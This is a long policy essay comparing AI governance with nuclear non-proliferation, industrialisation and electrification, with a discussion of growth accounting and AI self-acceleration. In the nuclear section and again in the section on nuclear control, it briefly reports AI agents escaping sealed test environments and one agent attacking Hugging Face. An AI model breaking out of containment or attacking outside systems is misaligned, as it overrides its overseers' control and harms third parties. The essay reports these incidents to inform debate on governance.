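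An AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation regime would leave the strongest systems with a few holders and make others apply for licensed access. Inspectors would check data centres, and the United States and China would have to agree on the rules. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes one version by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could own powerful chips. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international agreements. The nuclear precedent supports that order, since Congress put fissile material under government ownership in 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968.

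### Where the comparison breaks down

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz have made the fullest case against this view. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. They think export controls can still gain time but can't stop AI from spreading.

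Models are harder to control than chips because they can be copied. If 25 kilograms of uranium go missing, inspectors' records no longer match the stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so checking the owner's inventory would not reveal the theft.

The second objection is that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are by far the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics. States could therefore accept intrusive rules for the whole nuclear industry without disturbing most of their economies. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their models to as many users as possible.

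Kahn and Horowitz also argue that a bomb's value is all or nothing, while an AI system's value depends on how good it is. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. There is no equivalent moment when a country "gets" AI, so regulators have no clear line to police. However, imperfect controls on AI can still be worth having. A nuclear embargo has largely failed once the target builds its first few bombs, but a restriction that keeps a rival's AI a year behind may give some advantage while it lasts.

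Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence could bring back the all-or-nothing effect if whoever built it first gained a lasting lead. Aschenbrenner's case depends on such a lead. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily, with rivals close behind, has much less reason to want a state monopoly. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, adds that assuming an all-or-nothing contest is itself dangerous, because the same thinking drove some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race.

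Gibbons sees another difference between AI and nuclear weapons in what the US military calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and "under positive control", so that nobody steals one or fires it by accident. She thinks the most dangerous AI models would deserve the same care, but doubts that it is possible while companies race to distribute them. Keeping a model in the laboratory may not be enough either, because AI agents, unlike warheads, can try to get out. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

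### How well did nuclear control work?

Advocates of nonproliferation often cite John F. Kennedy's 1963 forecast that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The *Foreign Affairs* essay accepts these facts but gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors less credit for them than those advocates do.

South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The essay counts both raids as successes, but historians dispute the Iraqi case because Saddam Hussein expanded his secret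 weapons programme after the 1981 raid. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to withstand the pressure and acquire them.

Luck has also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to escort it home.

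Nonproliferation has still worked far better than Kennedy feared, with only nine nuclear states, though threats and expense explain much of that success. Their role makes it less likely that setting up an inspectorate would achieve the same result with AI. Sweden could give up an expensive weapon and lose little else, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose a commercial technology. The United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan because they relied on it for protection, but it has no such leverage over China.

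The politics may also be harder because, as the essay points out, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into action. Incidents in which models escaped their test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them.

### Dangerous capabilities inside a general technology

Defenders of the comparison between AI and the bomb can answer many of these objections by limiting it to some of AI's abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid.

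Kahn and Horowitz wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether risks of this kind were real. They added that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. That comparison seems weak, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while a model with the same knowledge is available at once to everyone with access to it. Companies have also begun to act as though the risk is real. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software.

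The narrower claim answers the objection about AI's many uses fairly well, because few people have a legitimate need for help with a deadly virus, but it does not address copying. The dangerous ability is part of a general model that may also help to design vaccines. A company can refuse certain requests on its own servers, but if somebody publishes or steals the weights, anyone who obtains them gets the ability too. Nuclear technology has a similar overlap, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors can cope with that because enrichment plants are few and stay in one place.

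Pathogens and cyberattacks also call for different treatment. A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker once people have patched it, so giving defenders a model a few months early can remove much of the danger. A new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, so the same head start achieves less against a biological threat. A government that took that threat seriously would want to restrict access to the model for years.

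### What enforcement would cost

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a free society could not easily sustain long-term restrictions on AI, because the burden of licensing models and limiting access to them would grow with time. Criminals would ignore the licences. Governments could watch the large data centres where companies train new models, but as training became cheaper, they would have to watch more and more people, using increasingly draconian methods.

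They also think that nonproliferation would create risks. If a handful of models served the whole economy, a single flaw could expose every product built on them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the early 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if a model's weights leaked, so they would rather work on resilience.

Their argument is strongest against restrictions meant to last. A government can supervise a few leading companies for a year without burdening many other people. The burden becomes severe only when the government tries to keep the same capability scarce after small firms and hobbyists can reproduce it. Someone who expects the first person who misuses that capability to cause a catastrophe may still think the restrictions are justified.

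Restricting AI to a few holders also raises the question of who supervises them. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a dangerous model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Many Americans are uneasy about giving one person that power, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives, by contrast, answer to investors. Gibbons wants binding oversight of every company that builds such models, which would take the final decision away from executives without requiring the state to own the technology.

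## The view that AI is closer to industrialisation

In a March 2026 reply to Thompson, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI and history, conceded that if only one private company could build nuclear weapons, no government would let it veto their use. He also conceded that the Pentagon could reasonably have rejected Anthropic's terms, since an army should not rely on a supplier that may cut it off. But he objected to the threat to ruin Anthropic for refusing to sell, and to the idea that AI's importance could justify it.

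### Patel's argument

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, because a bomb has one function while AI has thousands of applications across every part of the economy. He then applied Thompson's reasoning to industrialisation, which mattered enormously to national power. By the same logic, a government could have requisitioned any factory, dictated terms to any manufacturer and destroyed any business that refused. He argued that free societies did not handle industrialisation that way.

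Patel wants governments to treat AI as they treated industry, by banning or regulating particular uses without taking command of the whole. This is his answer to the possible objection that AI will produce weapons too dangerous for private firms to make. He argued that industry did so too, leading to aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb, all far beyond anything seventeenth-century Europe could have built or understood. He wants to forbid acts that would be unacceptable if a person did them, such as launching a cyberattack, and to pass laws that stop the government from building an AI-powered surveillance state.

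His other reason is that several firms can supply AI. The Pentagon did not need to force Anthropic to sell when it could buy from any of about half a dozen competitors. This would be a good point even if AI were purely a weapon, because armies buy missiles from competing firms without seizing those firms.

It also rests on a forecast, as Patel acknowledges. He would change his mind if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its "insurmountable lead" might let it take over the world. He wrote that it would then be unacceptable for that entity to be a private company. But he expects many firms to compete at each layer of the supply chain. His disagreement with Thompson and Aschenbrenner is therefore narrower than their comparisons suggest.

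The condition would be hard to act on. A government that waited until a company's lead was insurmountable would act too late. To act sooner, it would need some power to inspect companies and find out how far ahead each one was. Patel distrusts that kind of power. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that an administration could use them against a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help with surveillance. That fear is reasonable after the Anthropic dispute. But a duty to report test results would give officials much less power to abuse than a licensing agency would, and it might be enough to reveal a runaway lead.

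### When governments took command of industry

The history supports Patel less than he suggests. Democracies have repeatedly taken control of private industry, sometimes using powers their legislatures had created long before.

In 1871 Parliament authorised the British government to take over the railways in an emergency, and the government did so when war broke out in August 1914. The companies kept their shareholders and received compensation, but their lines ran as one system under government direction. The United States took over its railroads in December 1917, after the separate companies failed to clear a huge backlog of freight, and returned them in March 1920. Britain nationalised its railways outright in 1948, in peacetime.

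These cases count against Patel's argument about competition. The United States had hundreds of railroad companies in 1917, which was part of the problem because nobody could coordinate them. A government that needs one service can choose among suppliers, but in a major war it may need an industry's entire output, which gives it a reason to take over every supplier. If computing for AI became scarce in such a war, having half a dozen good AI companies would not protect any of them from being taken over.

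In 1874, a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London. The following year, Britain's Explosives Act required manufacturers to work in licensed factories and regulated how people stored and sold explosives. Mines and quarries still got the explosives they needed. This fits Patel's broader claim that governments regulated particular dangers and left most of industry alone, but not his preference for banning destructive end uses, because the Act controlled who could make and keep explosives before anyone misused them.

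Governments controlled the atomic bomb even more strictly. The US government owned both the fissile material and the plants that produced it, although Patel lists the bomb among the weapons that societies accommodated without taking over industry. Restrictions on aerial bombing achieved little. An 1899 Hague declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians during the Second World War.

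The most relevant law is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. The original act also allowed the president to requisition equipment and materials, a power that Congress let lapse in 1953. In April 1952 President Truman went further and ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, relying on his own constitutional powers. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted without authority.

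Patel's claim is false if it means that free societies never asserted a right to command factories, but a weaker version holds. Democracies mostly took command in wartime, for a limited period, under a statute and with compensation, and when Truman acted without a statute, he lost in court. None of these cases gave a government a general right to destroy a manufacturer that refused its terms. This history supports Patel's case against blacklisting Anthropic, but it gives less support against using the Defense Production Act, which Congress plainly meant to override a company's wishes about whose orders it fills first. It is harder to say whether the law also lets the government demand a version of Claude without its restrictions, because redesigning a product is different from delivering it early.

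### How large a change the comparison claims

"Industrialisation" is also a claim about scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels of change that people often run together:

- Narrowly transformative AI would change one area of life, such as warfare or education. Their historical example is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
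- Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A widespread rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI would also cause radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed permanent. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the precedents.

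At every level, the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the top level by plotting average world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both measures rise abruptly with the industrial revolution. They argue that no single technological change has had as broad an effect on such measures.

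The bomb, electricity and industrialisation belong to different levels, but the levels describe how much changes and imply little about how well anyone can control the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that removing electricity from a modern society would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Governments still regulate electricity. Irreversibility does imply that anyone who wants to influence the course of such a change should start early.

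Patel's evidence for comparing AI to industrialisation is mostly that it will have thousands of applications. That would put AI on the same level as electricity, and "general-purpose technology" would describe it just as well. Only another forecast in the same essay supports ranking AI with industrialisation, that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in government, the armed forces and private business.

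Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also makes the comparison with industrialisation depend on labour. He sees AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, with the gradual effects typical of one, but thinks it could become what he calls a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains. Its closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. On this account, AI could resemble electricity for some years and industrialisation later.

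One difficulty is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone trace the earlier revolutions to clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with other changes in society, rather than to single technologies. They suggest that AI might still qualify because it is an underlying method that produces its own cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that AI is a key development within another cluster, the computing and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, and not the start of a new revolution.

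Tamay Besiroglu drew another lesson from the cluster idea when he and Ege Erdil talked to Patel in April 2025. The two men had founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work and in which Patel is an investor. Besiroglu said that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion", a phrase usually applied to AI that rapidly improves itself, was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase drastically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth depended on all of them. He expects very capable AI to be one part of a similar set of changes.

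If Besiroglu is right, a company with by far the best AI would still lack most of what it needed to dominate an economy, which makes Patel's "insurmountable lead" less likely. But steam engines could not help people draft contracts or design railways. AI might help to produce the complementary changes that steam power had to wait for, in which case a lead in AI would be a much bigger advantage than a lead in steam engines was.

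### Two lessons from the same history

People who compare AI to industrialisation draw different conclusions from the comparison. Some think nobody needed to control industrialisation because it turned out well, while others think nobody could have controlled it, however it turned out.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, gives some support to the optimists. Makrehchi expects AI to cause upheaval and calls for strong safeguards, but holds that past disruptions "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". Great harm can occur before that happens. One example in the paper is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which it describes as absorbed within evolving states and markets. Yet epidemics and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states.

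Industrialisation also took a long time to benefit many of the people who lived through it. Kishtainy (2025) writes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that early in Britain's industrialisation output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. A worker aged 20 in 1800 would have been about 70 by then. Mechanised weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom survived by working 18-hour days for collapsing pay. New occupations such as engineer and telephone operator helped to raise wages, but too late to help the weavers much.

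The British state was already influencing the course of industrialisation in the 1810s, mainly in the factory owners' favour. The Luddites were skilled textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811. According to Brookings' *We should all be Luddites*, they feared the machines less than they feared who set the terms of the change, and the state backed the owners. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts.

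Mechanize defends the other conclusion in a blog post, "The future of AI is already written", which Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it. The company argues that people can restrain a technology when they have a good substitute. Countries can do without nuclear power because they can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, so many countries built them despite international pressure. Mechanize puts AI in the same class and predicts that any nation that chooses not to adopt it will quickly fall far behind.

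Plenty of nineteenth-century events support that fear. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain used steamships to tow its warships up Chinese rivers, and China had to cede Hong Kong and open five ports to foreign trade. American warships, some of them steam-powered, pressed Japan into opening its ports in 1854. Japan then industrialised so effectively that it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

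Ethiopia was one exception. It defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, though partly with imported rifles and artillery. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and this time conquered the country. A state with little industry could buy some industrial weapons, but it had trouble keeping up as they improved.

Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a country with twice its rival's output could gain the equivalent of 30 years' technological advantage, which might be enough for military dominance. The Cold War is a reason for caution, because Soviet nuclear weapons deterred the United States even though, by most estimates, the American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one for much of that period. Economic weakness did more damage to states without a nuclear deterrent.

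Refusing to industrialise was seldom safe for a state that others might attack, but countries still had some choice about how to industrialise. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for many industrial workers in 1883. The Soviet Union built its factories under state ownership, while the United States relied mainly on private firms. All three became industrial powers, but an ordinary worker's life was very different in each.

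Drago thinks people can also steer the technology itself. Governments and investors supported renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it now competes on cost. This is a good example of what steering can achieve, but an easier case than AI, because renewable electricity does the same job as electricity from coal. Drago's other main example, that the Aztecs knew of the wheel but used it only on toys, is less helpful. It shows that a society can leave a useful invention aside, but Mechanize could reply that such societies suffer for it once they meet better-equipped rivals.

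Drago's objection to Mechanize's method is more persuasive. If every technology that people restrained turns out not to have offered a decisive advantage, no example could count against the theory. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that the theory treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it might improve. That is possible, but anyone who relies on it needs to explain how coordination would improve before the important decisions about AI have been made.

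The benefits of AI are not guaranteed, even if its spread is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of technological determinism and presents it as a reason for concern, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may not look after them.

### What the view implies for control

If AI is like industrialisation, attempts to control the spread of AI as a whole look unpromising. Other states would see an attempt to keep AI from them as an attempt to keep them poor and weak, and they could point to precedents. Restricting particular dangerous products is more realistic, as the licensing of explosives suggests.

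Patel relies on AI spreading because competition stops any one company from gaining too much power. But he recognises that this spread also makes a company's refusal to help the government less effective. He estimates that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras. At the prices of cheap open models in early 2026, having AI examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the cost to fall tenfold annually. He thinks that even if the three leading companies all refused to help with surveillance, the government could soon use an open-weight model good enough for the job.

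For this reason, he mostly hopes to control use through laws that bind the government as well as private citizens. His own example shows how such laws can fail. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The agency relied on a law that allowed it to obtain "relevant" records, and a secret court had accepted that all of them were relevant. Patel cites this to show why Anthropic should not trust the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal, but it also gives reason to doubt that a new law would be enough. Congress did end the programme in 2015, after Snowden's leak made it public. Legal limits on surveillance therefore depend on outsiders being able to find out what the agency is doing.

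People who hold this view disagree most about whether AI's course can be controlled. Even those who foresee an enormously important change may be able to do very little about it. Besiroglu takes up the economist Robin Hanson's question of what someone in the 1500s could have done to improve today's world. Besiroglu thinks people now are in an even worse position to influence the distant future, because much more is going to change. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had also questioned whether an impact as large as the industrial revolution's should affect what people do now.

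Patel and Erdil tested this on the end of slavery. Patel credited the British abolitionists, who persuaded an empire to use its power against slavery. Erdil thought economic change mattered more, since industrialisation had made slavery inefficient, and he noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s although Britain hadn't forced it to. The American case supports Patel's view. Demand from cotton mills made slavery more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. It took a civil war to free them. Industrialisation was compatible with slavery for a long time, so political action changed its course.

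Erdil still thinks people should act, but he would rather strengthen institutions than write detailed plans, because events tend to make such plans obsolete. Before the Second World War, he says, the British government expected hundreds of thousands of casualties from bombing within the first few weeks, which was more than Britain suffered from air raids in the whole war. Kishtainy is more hopeful about deliberate steering, because governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century, although they are largely leaving the choices about AI to corporations. Both men's advice depends on institutions having time to notice what is happening and respond. During industrialisation, Britain's institutions had several decades and still responded too slowly to help the hand-loom weavers.

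## How broad and how fast the change is

People who compare AI to electricity expect it to add to economic growth each year, slowly at first, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Many of those who compare it to industrialisation expect the pace of growth itself to change, as it did in Britain. In Crafts's 2003 working-paper version of *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, total British output grew by 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.7% over the next half-century and 2.4% between 1831 and 1873. The acceleration took about a century, and for much of that time nobody could have been sure that it was happening. It is similarly hard to tell today whether AI will change the pace of growth, and the answer largely determines how long governments have to make rules.

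### What steam, electricity and computing added

Crafts used growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. A new technology can add to growth because firms install more of the new equipment, or because people get more out of the same labour and equipment. Economists estimate the effect of extra equipment by multiplying the equipment's growth rate by its share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, for example, British steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only about 0.4% of national income. By this method, the extra steam power contributed less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year.

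The steam figures below come from that working paper and include railways. The others come from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

| Technology | Country and period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
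| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Only the electricity figures include the wider gains from reorganising factories. Without those gains, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s. American statisticians also adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody could do for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment raised computing's contribution by about 0.2 points, so computing would still lead steam without it.

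Steam added so little at first because it was expensive. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but water power remained cheaper for many users, and steam did not match it as a source of power until 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines. By then railways accounted for more than half of steam's contribution. Crafts estimated a delay of about 80 years between the invention and its largest effect on productivity, compared with about 40 for electricity.

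In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, steam's measurable contribution to the economy was still close to zero. AI's small contribution so far is therefore weak evidence that it will stay small. It isn't evidence of a coming boom either, because a technology that never became important would also have contributed little at this stage. Prices are more informative. The price of steam power hardly moved for three decades, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply every year since ChatGPT appeared. AI therefore seems unlikely to take 80 years to make a large contribution.

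Some forecasts for AI fall within the historical range. *AI and Productivity* (Haskel, 2025) compares Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.064 points a year with a range of 0.14 to 0.38 from Gal and colleagues. Both estimates count efficiency gains but not investment in new equipment, so they would be somewhat higher on Crafts's method. The top of Gal's range would put AI roughly level with steam at its peak. But both forecasts are based on the time AI can save on existing tasks, so they would be much too low if AI also helped people invent things faster.

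### Why factories took forty years

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, they put a motor on every machine and got rid of the shafts.

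Saving energy was a minor benefit, since fuel was usually 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. But without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. Some manufacturers reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

The economic historian Paul David made this the standard explanation for electricity's delayed effect on productivity. Adapting the economist Robert Solow's joke about computers, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". An owner with a sound building and working shafts had little reason to scrap them, so firms got much of the gain only when they built new factories around small motors. Efficiency in American manufacturing then grew by 5.3% a year in the 1920s, up from 0.5% a year over the previous two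 decades. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, traced the surge to this new kind of factory. By another of their estimates, which Crafts used, motors on individual machines explain about half of the surge.

Old buildings were not the only obstacle to electrification. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, linked delays in adoption to the state of power transmission and financial markets. It also found that manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. AI reaches most offices over connections they already have, so if missing power lines caused much of electricity's delay, AI should have its effect sooner. If the main cause was the need to redesign the work, firms adopting AI have the same problem, and one that adds a chatbot to its old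 procedures is like a mill that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

### Trying a tool, using it and producing more

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. The average delay after invention was 45 years, though newer technologies arrived sooner. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them.

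People can try new AI almost immediately. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 Sam Altman said that 800 million people used it every week. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison's first power station opened in Manhattan, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to David (1990). But the ChatGPT figure includes people who ask only one question a week, so it doesn't show how much people use it.

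Regular use by businesses has grown more slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they had used AI in the past two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures are not comparable with those. On a consistent question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. That looks faster than the spread of electric motors in factories, which took a decade to go from under 5% to 25%. However, a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little, while the figures for motors measure how much of the machinery ran on electricity.

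Software is the best place to look for AI's effects on output because programmers have adopted it so widely. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Download counts exclude software that firms write for themselves, and new products need time to find users. Even so, the gap suggests that writing code was not the main limit on how much useful software people got.

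*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is about half a percentage point a year, close to what electricity added annually between 1899 and 1929. Executives may be poor forecasters, but their expectations fit an ordinary general-purpose technology better than a break with past growth.

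### Whether AI speeds up invention

Slow growth in the early years does not rule out a larger change. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. If AI is also a new method of invention, its effects should appear first in research, perhaps years before they appear in national output.

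AI companies are an obvious place to look for change, since their researchers write a lot of code and get the newest models first. Cunningham and colleagues collected the companies' figures. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company also says its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

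These figures come from companies with an interest in looking advanced, and none of them measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge more code without discovering anything, and a 100-fold increase may start from almost nothing. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved so much since then that we can infer little about today's tools from the slowdown. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to discount Anthropic's fourfold estimate, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

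They also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and those models may help researchers find even better algorithms. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so even fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration. The gain from each improvement would have to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next.

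Their rough calculation has three parts:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has recently tripled each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. So a 1% increase in effort has yielded about a 1% increase in efficiency.
2. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must then raise research effort by at least 1%. This works out at about 15% for each full point on the index.

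Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by taking Anthropic's fourfold figure at face value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the effect of each point seems to be growing.

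The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. Changing only that input would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But if Claude has only doubled researchers' productivity, each point has been worth about 4%, which is below either threshold. New coding agents may also have made research effort grow faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. With this much uncertainty, the calculation is a weak reason for confidence either way, but it does identify the quantities that people need to measure.

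### Weak links

Some economists expect that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth, however well it does the others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out a version of this "weak links" argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 are unchanged, so the project now takes 19 days. That is about 5.3 times faster, and more than half of the 19 days goes on work that AI has not sped up. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

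The software figures fit this pattern. Programmers can write code much faster, but somebody still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and find people who want it. In AI research, experiments may be the slow part, because a faster researcher still has to wait for chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model.

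A similar limit applies to the whole economy, much of which is physical work, such as cutting hair or soothing a crying toddler, to use Kishtainy's examples. Kishtainy also reports that William Nordhaus tested the conditions for runaway growth and found most of them far from being met. Nordhaus did this before today's models existed, so his results are better evidence about the economy before those models than about how AI could change it.

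Growth can still be very rapid even if weak links prevent an explosion. If output rose 5.3-fold over 30 years, it would grow by about 5.7% a year, a pace no country at the technological frontier has kept up for that long. The list of hard tasks can also shrink. In the example, if AI learned to do nine of the remaining 10 days' work, the project could become up to 100 times faster. People may also find ways to avoid a slow step, as factory owners did when they got rid of their shafts.

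AI progress may come in spurts, with fast growth until a bottleneck slows it, then more if somebody removes the bottleneck. It may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than for messier work. AI could then get much better at improving certain algorithms while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

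### How long governments would have

If AI follows electricity's path, governments should have decades to deal with most of its effects on work and industry, but much less time for misuse. New York and Wisconsin began regulating electricity rates 25 years after Edison's first station opened.

Regulators would find it harder to respond if research accelerated inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. The usual statistics on jobs and productivity would look reassuring until a company released a much stronger model or started using one internally. To detect the acceleration before then, regulators would need information from inside the companies.

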